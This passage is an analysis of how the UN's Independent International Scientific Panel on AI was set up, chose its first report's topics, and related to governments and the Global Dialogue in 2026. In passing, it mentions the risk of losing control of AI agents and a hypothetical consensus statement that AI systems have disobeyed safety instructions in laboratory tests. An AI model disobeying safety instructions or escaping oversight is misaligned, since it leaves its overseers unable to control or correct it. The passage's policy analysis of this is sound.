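The exclusion of military AI is the firmest limit on the questions the panel can address. The early drafts did not mention it. On 4 June the co-facilitators described the Global Digital Compact as applying to the "non-military domain", and on 24 June they applied the limit to the UN General Assembly resolution itself. The July draft extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and that wording stayed in the final text. The limit appears in the preamble, which the Assembly usually uses for background rather than decisions, but the panel would struggle to use that distinction to defend publishing a chapter on autonomous weapons.

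The boundary is less clear for systems with both civilian and military uses. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the limit could exclude many such systems, although they have clear consequences for human rights. For example, software that picks out vehicles in drone footage can count lorries at a border crossing or help choose targets. The panel can presumably assess how often the software makes mistakes at the border. The resolution leaves the panel to judge whether it could add that the same error rate would be far more dangerous in a war, and a cautious panel would probably omit this.

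Governments also kept a large say in who sits on the panel. The June drafts required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states "and other nominations". The co-facilitators removed this requirement from the UN General Assembly draft of 17 July and asked instead for candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The final text restored the requirement, but only for nominations from member states. Universities and scientific academies could still nominate people, but the Secretary-General was not required to give those nominations the same consideration.

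The phrase does not oblige the Secretary-General to pick any government's candidate, but it gives governments grounds for complaint if their candidates fare badly. Some governments wanted a much stronger role. Rahimi-Midani quotes Iran's position that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". On the day of adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its priorities.

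The Assembly makes the final decision on the Panel's 40 members. Under the 4 June text, it would have received a "closed list", which suggests that governments could accept or reject the names only as a group. The word "closed" had been removed by 24 June, and the adopted text does not make clear whether governments may replace individuals. They have not tested this so far, since the Assembly appointed all 40 recommended candidates in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 according to Newsday. The zero draft would have allowed members to serve twice, but the resolution does not specify whether they can serve again after their three-year terms, so experts who want a second term have to consider how governments will view them.

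Donors also have some influence, since the panel's voluntary contributions may come from companies and foundations as well as states. In March the Group of 77 asked for full transparency about funding, and the rule on publishing contributions entered the draft on 24 June. The resolution does not prevent a donor from paying only for work on a subject it chooses. The panel could refuse such an offer, but if it had little other money, work on the subjects with donors might be finished first.

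The first drafts committed the Assembly to reviewing the panel and the Dialogue as part of its review of the Global Digital Compact. The Group of 77 had opposed such a review in March, and by the end of June the text had changed. Under the new wording, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference. This made action optional but raised the stakes, because a decision on continuation could end the panel, while a review might only produce recommendations. The first panel members' terms would otherwise run until early 2029.

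Before that decision, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must hold talks among governments on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Earlier drafts had aimed for a formal declaration or a resolution, which CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) treated as the main issue in July. The common understandings are a weaker result, but they still go to the same review in which the Assembly may decide the panel's future. The panel does not have to adopt these policy priorities as topics, but its members will know what they are and that some governments will want the next report to reflect them.

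## How the UN AI Panel chose the topics of its first report

The 40 members of the UN AI Panel chose the topics of their first report themselves in the spring of 2026, without a list from any government. But they decided to concentrate on what mattered for policy, so they had to work out what governments cared about. They also had to publish before the Global Dialogue met for the first time, in Geneva on 6 July.

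### The appointment vote

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates. He explained in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates first. The agencies therefore helped to decide who would write the panel's reports, even though governments had been wary of letting UN agencies advise on those reports.

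Governments had about a week to consider the proposed panel members. The Secretary-General announced the names on 4 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and the General Assembly voted on 12 February. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the United States requested a recorded vote. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the list, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

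The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", objecting to the panel's existence rather than to anything it might study. Two US professors on the list, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still joined the panel.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing a possible conflict of interest from the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names at once, so Ukraine could withhold support from the Russian expert only by withholding it from everyone. Mexico regretted that the vote had covered the whole list.

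The panel's supporters made the suggestions about topics. China urged the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power they need for AI. The Group of 77 expected scientific assessments of risks, opportunities and governance, and advice aimed at fair access to the technology. The United Kingdom instead asked the members to agree among themselves how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

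### Who the members are

The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. Nineteen are nationals of China or of countries in the Group of 77, but at least five of those 19 work mainly at universities in Europe or North America, including Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton and Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon. They know their home countries, but they have research budgets and colleagues that few scientists there have.

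The panel is less diverse by discipline than by nationality. Most members are computer scientists. The members' short biographies identify one journalist (Ressa), one philosopher, one specialist in children's rights and one economist, Leslie Teo of Singapore. A panel with one economist can still summarise research on jobs and growth, but few of its members could identify which questions economists have neglected.

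Some members announced beforehand what they would push for. Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso told AI4D, a network for research on AI and development, that he would advocate for assessments centred on "lived realities". In UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, the Egyptian computer scientist Mennatallah El-Assady raised human control over decisions, the neglect of many languages and cultures, and watermarks for AI-generated content. The report later covered languages in a box, a map and several other passages, and watermarks in half a sentence.

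The report also draws on the members' own research. A page on why fluent text need not be true adapts an article that panel member Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote. The claim that more than 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems but remain unserved comes from a study that another member, Anna Korhonen, co-wrote. This is not improper, since the Assembly appointed the members for their expertise, but 40 other scientists would have chosen different material for those pages.

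Five members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) still criticized companies over safety testing. It wrote that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluations themselves, so assurance of safety depends mostly on "developer goodwill".

### Seven groups and a deadline

Bengio gave the fullest account of the process on 19 June, when the Co-Chairs first met the General Assembly. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), he explained that the panel as a whole had identified seven themes and formed a working group for each:

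- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses of AI in research, health care, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security, wider systems and the environment
- human rights, democracy and the information people rely on
- culture, personal flourishing and autonomy, and the safety of children
- the management, governance and reliability of AI.

Each member then ranked the groups and chose the one where they thought they could contribute most. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule and raised problems at the panel's weekly plenary but had no extra say over the content. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.

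In April the panel met for three days in Madrid and settled the report's structure and scope. Those discussions led to a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. The group met weekly, and any panel member could join. Three non-members from the UN University helped draft the report and answered to the panel on substance. Staff from five UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, served as rapporteurs.

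The process was open to the panel's members. As Bengio described it, they ranked the groups by how well each fitted their own knowledge, but did not rank topics. Choosing groups this way can affect a report's balance without anyone intending it. If twelve members had chosen AI science and three had chosen economics, the science group could have read four times as much, even if the panel thought the two subjects equally important. Bengio did not give the groups' sizes.

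The deadline probably mattered more than any of these arrangements. The panel first met in March, and Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. Bengio told the Assembly that they knew from the beginning they could not be comprehensive, so they settled on a preliminary assessment. They also had no time for a public call for topics. IPBES requires submissions six months before its plenary considers them, and the panel had less time than that between its appointment and the Geneva meeting. Bengio mentioned a mechanism for consulting outside experts and stakeholders only as something the panel might set up later.

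People writing in a hurry often rely on existing summaries. Ressa told the Assembly that the International AI Safety Report had been an important source for the panel, which had relied on its synthesis of risks and impacts. The edition published that February covered only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Some of the choices governments made at Bletchley Park in 2023, when they commissioned a report on frontier AI, may therefore have influenced the UN panel through this source.

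### What "policy-relevant" lets in

The resolution calls for a report that is policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. Bengio emphasized policy relevance to the Assembly, saying the panel wanted to highlight the parts of the scientific literature that matter for coming policy decisions.

To judge whether a topic is relevant to policy, a scientist has to predict which decisions governments will face, and the easiest evidence is what governments say they are worried about. Software that sets warehouse workers' shifts may affect millions of people, but if no delegation mentions it, it will seem less relevant than the AI gap between rich and poor countries, which delegations mention constantly. Delegations can therefore influence the panel's choice of topics without contacting its members, because the members read their statements.

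China's February request on capacity-building may be an example. In June, Bengio described the panel's seventh working group as covering management, capacity-building and reliability. But the panel could have chosen capacity-building without China's request, because many members come from countries that lack capacity. Ressa said the internal debate had ranged from risks to opportunities, and that members from the "global majority" had argued strongly for examining the opportunities.

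The panel uses the second half of the phrase to keep politics out. At the launch on 1 July, according to a United Nations transcript, Bengio distinguished truth from preferences and said that mixing them distorts the truth. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it advised the panel to leave policy to the Dialogue. This is a good reason for the panel not to make recommendations. But avoiding recommendations does not remove what Parkhurst calls issue bias, because deciding which truths to collect first is partly a matter of preference.

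### The groups compared with the Dialogue's subjects

Resolution 79/325 gives the Dialogue seven subjects to discuss. The panel did not have to follow them, but comparing them with the panel's working groups shows roughly how much the scientists' agenda resembled the governments'.

| Subject for the Dialogue | Closest working group | What the preliminary report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Security, systems and environment | A chapter, plus sections on testing AI and on AI agents |
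| Gaps in countries' AI capacity | Management, governance and reliability | A section on the "AI divide" |
| Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Several groups | Much of the report |
| Interoperability of governance approaches | Management, governance and reliability | Passages on how fragmented the rules are, but no comparison of them |
| Human rights | Human rights, information and democracy | A chapter and a section |
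| Transparency, accountability and human oversight | None by name | Passages in the sections on agents and human rights |
| Open-source software, open data and open AI models | None by name | A table and a full-page box on open models, but little on open data |

Two topics in the working groups' titles, the environment and child safety, are not mentioned in the Dialogue's list. Child safety could fall under human rights, and the list's third subject is broad enough to include almost any social issue.

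The group titles are a poor guide to the report's contents. No group is devoted to open-source AI, but the panel set out four degrees of openness in a table, from models whose developers share nothing to models that outsiders help to build. It said that countries can adapt an open model and keep sensitive data at home, but that the developer cannot withdraw the model or see how people misuse it. The accompanying box names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. Each comes from a company that employs a panel member, although a history of open models would almost have to include Llama.

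The environment, by contrast, is named in a group's title but takes up only one of the six key points in that group's chapter, while cybersecurity gets a box of more than a page. The panel gave children much more attention. It singled out their rights for particular concern in its section on human rights, returned to their safety in a later chapter, and included a case study of a 14-year-old who killed himself after an intense relationship with a chatbot.

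Interoperability is the clearest gap. The panel mostly uses the word to mean common protocols that let AI agents communicate and make payments, while the Dialogue's subject is whether one country's AI rules can work alongside another's. The panel wrote that the rules diverge and sometimes contradict each other, but it did not explain where, for example, European and Chinese rules could fit together.

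The overlap is weak evidence of political influence, because almost any group of AI experts would have picked safety, jobs and human rights. It does help show who would cover the subjects that the International AI Safety Report dropped in 2026. The UN AI Panel gave industry concentration and the gap between countries a section each. It covered privacy and bias in short passages, the environment at slightly greater length, and copyright in a few words.

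### Scope, evidence gaps and next steps

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that it had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks and had not tried to cover them all. The report mainly covers general-purpose AI, though its chapter on health, education and agriculture deals largely with systems built for one task.

The panel left out military AI, as the resolution requires, and applied this limit according to who uses a technology. It treats chemical and biological misuse in the military domain as outside its mandate, but lists the same misuse by non-state actors among the questions it could not yet answer. Bengio told the Assembly that criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks were also a matter for the panel. This is a practical way to handle technologies with both civilian and military uses, although it prevents the panel from examining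 military use of the same tools.

The panel gave seven examples of subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions:

- whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy
- the effect on jobs
- the help AI gives to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons
- the environmental cost
- the full effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
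- whether rules and other governance instruments work
- how individual use of AI adds up to changes in society.

On jobs, for instance, the report cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. On governance, it counts more than 40 types of instrument and finds that their practical effects are rarely measured. The National Research Council observed that lists like this in other assessments can steer research funders, so the panel's choice of what to list within each topic can also influence what gets studied.

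The panel next planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, among other possible subjects. It also said it would take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

The offer is remarkable because the drafters of the resolution had removed the provision for passing the Dialogue's suggestions to the panel in June 2025, and a year later the panel volunteered to listen to them anyway. The offer to take on new tasks goes further, because the resolution gives governments no right to set any. It also seems to conflict with a statement near the end of the same report that each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The two statements are compatible if "Member States" means the whole Assembly acting together, as the ozone parties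 do. The panel did not say that it meant this, or explain what it would do if one large country, or twenty small ones, asked it to take on a task.

### The dispute over what came first

A week after publication, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel had not explained its choice of topics. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found it unclear why the report gave prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and much less attention to the everyday harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but argued that without an account of how the panel selected and ranked topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgement or merely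 who happened to be on the panel.

The critics are not hostile to the project. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

They are largely right that the panel has not explained its choice of topics. The report's short passage on process mentions a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones, but gives no criteria for choosing topics. Bengio told the Assembly that the test was policy relevance, but he did not say how the panel applied it, or which themes it considered and rejected. IPBES does publish unsuccessful requests, although its ranking has weaknesses. The United Kingdom asked the same day how the panel would prioritise research questions over its three years, and neither Co-Chair answered that part aloud.

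The charge about emphasis is harder to support. The report's evidence section has eight headings. Two mainly concern what frontier systems can do and whether people can control them, and a third concerns the few companies and countries that build them. The other five are about unequal results, unequal capacity, the conditions that make AI useful, damage to public information, and human rights. The executive summary's account of risks begins with sexual abuse images, chatbots that flatter vulnerable users, and disinformation. It covers catastrophic outcomes afterwards, in a paragraph that starts with "Looking ahead".

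The criticism applies more to the report's launch than to its text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said on its website that its central warning was about safeguards failing to keep pace with capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". Ressa gave reporters three headlines, two of which were about the speed of progress and the loss of control. Many people will have encountered the report only through these statements.

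Some details of the text support the critics. Bias, an everyday harm of existing systems, gets a few sentences in each of two sections. The panel also wrote, in a paragraph that cites no studies, that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain autonomy. It did not include loss of control in its list of evidence gaps. Yet when Indonesia asked on 19 June about the most important question science had not answered, Bengio gave the example of how to ensure that AI systems follow instructions. If that question is still so open, the panel should have listed it as an evidence gap.

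Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel relied on figures from AI developers and groups close to them, even though it had warned that developers evaluate their own work. This reliance may explain part of the report's emphasis. Companies and testing groups publish new scores for frontier models every few weeks, but nobody publishes monthly figures on wrongful refusals by a welfare office's software. Authors with six weeks to write will find more to say about frontier models. Oweke described the same pull towards well-studied subjects, which a longer schedule would weaken but not remove.

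### The price of agreement

Ressa told the General Assembly that "consensus has a cost". She explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She said governments should therefore read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Wording that a whole panel accepts can be a minimum statement of concern for some members and a compromise for others. Suppose that ten members think AI agents will soon escape human control, twenty think it possible and ten think it unlikely. All 40 might agree only that AI systems have disobeyed safety instructions in laboratory tests. That statement would understate the concern of the ten most worried members, but the ten least worried might still find it more alarming than they would like. Enthusiasts for AI's benefits presumably had to compromise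 too, so the report could also understate the benefits they expect.

The panel's rules did not require everyone to agree. Bengio said that the members discussed in Madrid what would happen if one person objected strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would review the final text and either sign off or have their disagreement stated at the end, so nobody could veto the majority's view. Nobody recorded a dissent, and the report includes a general notice that its members broadly agree but need not endorse every point.

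Readers have judged this agreement in opposite ways. A commentary on a Fudan University website said the report's real value was that experts from different countries had reached a high degree of consensus so quickly. Tucker and colleagues thought the panel had smoothed over the disagreements it was supposed to document. The panel did report some disputes among outside experts. For example, its economics chapter includes both forecasts of less than 1% extra productivity over ten years and a scenario in which output rises tenfold. But the panel did not report disputes among its own members or grade its findings by confidence, as IPCC authors do.

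Bengio had less freedom as co-chair of the UN AI Panel than he had with the International AI Safety Report. He had the final say over that report and could print three incompatible expert opinions on loss of control next to one another. On the panel, he had to find wording that 39 other people would sign. According to Ressa, national differences were not the hardest part, and members easily reached agreement across them on most issues. The panel's published text does not show which sentences were hard to agree on or what members removed to reach agreement.

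## What governments asked the UN AI Panel to study in 2026

On 19 June 2026, twelve days before the UN AI Panel published its preliminary report, governments told its Co-Chairs face to face for the first time what they wanted the panel to study. Bengio could already describe the report's four main parts to them, so their requests came too late to change much in it. The requests could still affect the thematic briefs and the first full annual report, due by May 2027.

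The Co-Chairs responded warmly to many of the requests but accepted only topics the panel had already covered or was already considering.

### The meeting on 19 June

This was the first of the interactive dialogues that the General Assembly had provided for in 2025. Four groups of countries, 30 individual countries and the Holy See spoke over nearly three hours, according to an unofficial, machine-generated United Nations transcript. The United States, which had voted against the panel's members in February, did not speak. Each country had three minutes before its microphone cut out, and Algeria had time for only one of the two questions it had announced.

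The Co-Chairs answered in two rounds, after the first 11 speakers and again at the end. In the table, "no answer" means they did not respond aloud. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, also invited delegations to send written questions, so some may have received a reply later.

| Who asked | Topic | The Co-Chairs' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | The AI divide, financing, technology transfer and barriers caused by intellectual property | Accepted for the AI divide, which the report already covered; no answer on the rest |
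| Group of 77, China, the Philippines | Concrete recommendations, especially for developing countries | Declined |
| European Union | Nine thematic briefs | Accepted for two that the panel was already discussing; no decision on the other seven |
| India, Morocco | The benefits of AI as well as its risks | Accepted; members had already debated both |
| Brazil, Latvia | AI's effect on the reliability of public information | Accepted; already in the report |
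| Latvia, Pakistan | Languages that AI serves badly | Accepted; already in the report |
| Luxembourg | Children's rights and safety | Accepted; already in the report, with a brief under discussion |
| Nepal, United Arab Emirates | Energy use and the environment | No direct answer, but a brief was already under discussion |
| Russia | Human oversight and self-improving AI | Deferred; Bengio said self-improvement deserved more than the report's brief mention |
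| Indonesia | Differences between generations | Not treated as a separate topic |
| Bangladesh, the Philippines | Effects on jobs | Bengio discussed automation in general but promised nothing |
| Bangladesh | Dependence on large technology companies | No answer |
| Republic of Korea | Where existing rules work and where new problems remain | No direct answer, though a brief on governance was under discussion |
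| United Kingdom | How AI spreads and enters critical sectors | No answer |
| Uganda | Sharing the profits from AI; uses in farming, health and education | Accepted for farming and education, already in the report; no answer on profits |
| United Arab Emirates | People with disabilities; humanitarian work | No answer |

Only the request for policy recommendations was clearly refused. The Group of 77 asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio said it would not, because recommending policies would quickly politicise the panel. China and the Philippines still asked for recommendations after he said this, and Kenya said it looked forward to them. Developing countries disagreed on the issue, however. India, which had aligned itself with the Group's statement, warned the panel against prescribing policy.

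Russia wanted the panel to avoid military uses of AI, and nobody asked it to study them. Bengio agreed that the mandate required the panel to avoid them.

The European Union made the most specific request. It suggested briefs on recent AI developments, the environment, human rights due diligence (a company's checks on whether its products harm people's rights), education, jobs, children, cybersecurity, malicious use by non-state actors, and AI's contribution to development and well-being. Ressa then listed the briefs that the panel had discussed. They would cover the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, and perhaps AI in space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. Only the environment and children appear on both lists, and the EU's request is unlikely to be the reason, because the panel had discussed both before the EU spoke.

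Russia came closest to getting a new commitment. It asked how people could keep control as AI systems help to build their own successors. Bengio said there was no scientific answer yet and that the report covered the question only very briefly. If the panel returns to the question in 2027, that will be weak evidence that Russia's question was the reason, because Bengio has worked on the control of advanced AI for years.

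Most delegations raised the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not, but they wanted the panel to study different parts of it. The Group of 77 stressed infrastructure, finance and the transfer of technology, all of which would require rich countries to spend money or give up commercial advantage. The United Kingdom asked the panel to focus on access to scientific expertise, methods for evaluating AI and shared tools, "rather than infrastructure alone". Whether a chapter on "capacity-building" satisfied either side would depend on what it measured.

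Bengio, one of the Co-Chairs, credited the panel's three-day meeting in Madrid with getting the report finished, and asked governments to keep paying for such meetings. Some of those governments were also asking the panel to study particular topics, but no delegation publicly linked those requests to funding.

### Requests about how the panel works

Many of the questions on 19 June concerned the panel's methods. The United Kingdom asked whether the panel would publish its methodology and how it would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report. Ethiopia asked what gaps in method the panel had run into. The EU asked how the panel would respond to new developments between annual reports and how it handled members' links with technology companies. Switzerland asked for findings in language that officials can understand. No delegation asked for different members, and Brazil, Poland and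 the United Arab Emirates each said they were pleased to have a compatriot on the panel.

Some requests about method would also change which problems the panel studies. Indonesia asked it to involve more researchers from developing countries and to add regional case studies. Uganda asked how it would use African data and expertise. A study of AI in Ugandan clinics, for example, might be mostly about power cuts and missing records, which researchers in California seldom have to consider.

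Ressa addressed the worry about independence by distinguishing interest from interference. She said it was healthy for governments and companies to watch the panel closely. To guard against interference, the panel had continuing disclosures of members' interests, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could attend its meetings or see its documents. These are sensible protections against a company that wants an early look at a draft, but they do not help the panel decide how to respond when an ambassador openly asks for a brief on disability, which is an ordinary expression of interest.

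### How the Geneva Dialogue chose its themes

The Dialogue's first two Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had to organise two days of discussion around the seven subjects in the General Assembly's resolution. Tammsaar told reporters that they had "compressed" the seven into four clusters, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* shows how they did it:

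| Cluster | Subjects from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in capacity; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe AI systems; compatibility of countries' approaches to governance |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

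The grouping involved some choices. Open models were placed in the cluster on divides, where delegates were likely to discuss them mainly as a cheap way for poorer countries to obtain AI. They would have fitted equally well under safety, because developers cannot recall them once they are released.

The final cluster titles followed the resolution more closely than the draft titles did. The first cluster's draft title covered "societal, cultural and economic dimensions", while its final title listed all six kinds of implication that governments had agreed on in 2025. The final title of the safety cluster omitted the word "responsible". Repeating agreed wording gives nobody a reason to object. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij writes that designing the clusters took careful political deliberation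 to keep the support of every member state.

López and Tammsaar also received 1,532 written submissions by the end of April, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN has put the submissions online, so researchers could compare them with the panel's later choices.

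López and Tammsaar chose the Dialogue's four thematic clusters without using the panel's findings. The call for submissions had closed two months before the panel published anything. Delegates in Geneva later discussed the panel's report under those clusters, and ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, wrote that the Dialogue had addressed the findings through them.

### What governments told the panel in Geneva

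The draft programme set aside time for governments and other participants to respond to the panel's presentation. But on 6 July, after the Co-Chairs and one speaker from each of the seven working groups presented the report, the session ended without any government speaking, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Governments reacted later that day within prepared speeches of three to five minutes, which most ministers used to describe their national programmes.

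Several speakers welcomed the report, most of them briefly, but none of them asked the panel to study anything in particular. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, called the report useful for political leaders, and Lesotho welcomed its emphasis on policy choices. Spain's minister concluded from it that governments had little time left to act. The Group of 77 said the report scientifically confirmed concerns that developing countries had raised throughout the process. It also named four priorities, including permanent capacity-building and new ways to finance it, but addressed them to the Dialogue and the wider UN system.

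Audience members were more direct. A business consultant described brain activity measurements suggesting that people scrutinise AI's output less as they get used to it, and wanted the panel to study this. A speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation accepted the report's finding that access to AI does not guarantee benefits, but said that ownership mattered more. The speaker asked who could keep a model going after the grant ran out if a health ministry was running it on a foreign company's servers.

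The panel's speakers came close to the policy recommendations that Bengio had refused to make in June. The speaker on security called for rapid, coordinated international standards, and the speaker on culture and children said that companies would need incentives to make their products safe for children by design. Bengio repeated that the report recommended no policies, but then gave his opinion that AI's present path was "seriously dangerous" and told governments to wake up. Scientists may say such things about their own findings, but a government that opposes binding standards could reasonably ask whether the panel keeps to its mandate as strictly in its speeches as in its written report.

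### The Co-Chairs' summary

The Dialogue produces no negotiated text. López and Tammsaar instead wrote a summary, which came out in September, "finally", in the words of CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They identified four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI promises a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
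- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four areas includes a task for the panel or mentions its future work. The panel had promised in its report to take the outcomes of the Geneva Dialogue into account, which is hard to do when they are this broad. The panel could cite the third area to justify writing about children, or the second to justify writing about computing power, but it could have justified either subject without the Dialogue.

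The Dialogue also came too late to have much effect on any major panel work before the 2027 annual report. The panel finished its preliminary report before the delegates met in Geneva, and the summary appeared in the same month as the panel's first thematic brief.

### The review in 2027

The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, Baerbock's successor appointed two ambassadors to the UN as its Co-Chairs: Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea.

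Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors because they must also lead the governments' talks on "common understandings" about priority areas. De Mooij notes that López and Tammsaar still found differences over the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. The results go to the Global Digital Compact review in September 2027, which may also decide the panel's future.

The panel will be writing its annual report during these talks. López told reporters that the report and her summary would together form the basis for the common understandings, so negotiators will have a direct interest in what the panel covers. In June, Korea asked the panel to identify where existing rules are enough and where there is a case for global ones. Its ambassador, Cha, now leads the negotiations, where that analysis would be very useful. If Cha repeats the request, the panel will probably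 find it harder to ignore.

The prospect of renewal can influence which subjects the panel chooses, even if nobody asks it for anything. Suppose it has time for one more brief before September 2027 and equally good evidence on two subjects: the shortage of computing power in poor countries, which most of the Assembly wants to discuss, and police use of face recognition, which would embarrass dozens of governments that are about to vote on the panel's future. The members can work out for themselves which brief governments would prefer, and may sincerely decide that it is also more relevant to policy. Since the report would be sound and its subject important, readers would have no reason to suspect that the coming vote had influenced the choice.

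Anticipating what governments want can also keep a panel's work from being ignored, as the Global Biodiversity Assessment was. But the panel may then neglect subjects that many governments would like to avoid, because those subjects have few sponsors in the Assembly.

This pressure has limits. The panel has broad support in the Assembly, so one annoyed government is unlikely to end it, although a large bloc could. The members' careers depend more on other scientists than on ambassadors. Some governments also want the panel to say uncomfortable things. France told the Co-Chairs in June not to be afraid of sounding the alarm.

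UN officials also have a stake in renewal. Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy, said in Geneva that the Dialogue "cannot be just one or two iterations". His office coordinates the 2027 meeting, taking over from ITU and UNESCO.

### Letting the panel guide the Dialogue

De Mooij proposes instead that the panel should influence the Dialogue, with Williams and Cha treating its work as a "scientific compass" when they plan their consultations and the second Dialogue. In January, before the panel had any members, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a roadmap to help the Dialogue settle its priorities. CCIA, the technology companies' association, had wanted something similar in the 2025 resolution. De Mooij's version needs no change to the rules, since the Dialogue's Co-Chairs are free to consult whatever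 they like.

The proposal would fix an obvious fault in the Geneva programme. If López and Tammsaar had been able to read the report first, they could have built a session around one of its evidence gaps, such as whether governance instruments work, and given ministers something specific to argue about. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, written for Tech Policy Press by the co-leader of Geneva's session on safety, describes a similar order, in which the panel builds the evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers.

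It would also make the panel's choice of topics matter more to governments. If a chapter in the report led to a session at the Dialogue, and perhaps to inclusion in the common understandings, a government that wanted the session would have good reason to press for the chapter. Some of the political bargaining over the Dialogue's agenda would then move to the panel, which has no published procedure for handling it.

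If each body takes its topics from the other, a subject that both have overlooked would have no obvious way to get onto either agenda.

The economic power of AI companies is one topic that could be overlooked in this way. No cluster in Geneva mentioned it, and the Co-Chairs' summary mostly treats concentration as a gap between countries, which leaves out what a dominant company can do to its customers, its workers and the governments that buy from it. Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth-led non-profit, complained from the floor that public institutions sign multimillion-dollar contracts with the same companies they are supposed to regulate. In June, Bangladesh had asked the Co-Chairs how countries that mostly use AI could prevent their dependence on large technology companies from being used against them, but it got no answer.

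The panel has paid more attention to market power than the Dialogue has. Its preliminary report has a separate section on industry concentration, and its speaker on economics told the Geneva meeting that the unresolved question was who captures the value AI creates. But none of the seven possible briefs Ressa listed was about market power.

### How to tell whether a request worked

A request will often match a later topic by coincidence. A brief on AI and the environment would match requests from the EU, Nepal and the United Arab Emirates. It would also suit the panel's own working group on the subject and Guterres, who launched a campaign in June for AI companies to disclose their energy and water use. The brief would therefore be almost no evidence that any of them had persuaded the panel.

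A brief on a narrow topic that the panel had not mentioned before someone asked about it would be much better evidence that requests influence its work. Good candidates are human rights due diligence from the EU's list, Uganda's question about sharing profits, and the United Arab Emirates' question about disability. If the panel published a brief on one of these within about a year, and no scandal or burst of new research had drawn attention to the topic, the request would be a likely cause. The evidence would be stronger still if the panel had postponed one of the briefs on Ressa's list to make room.

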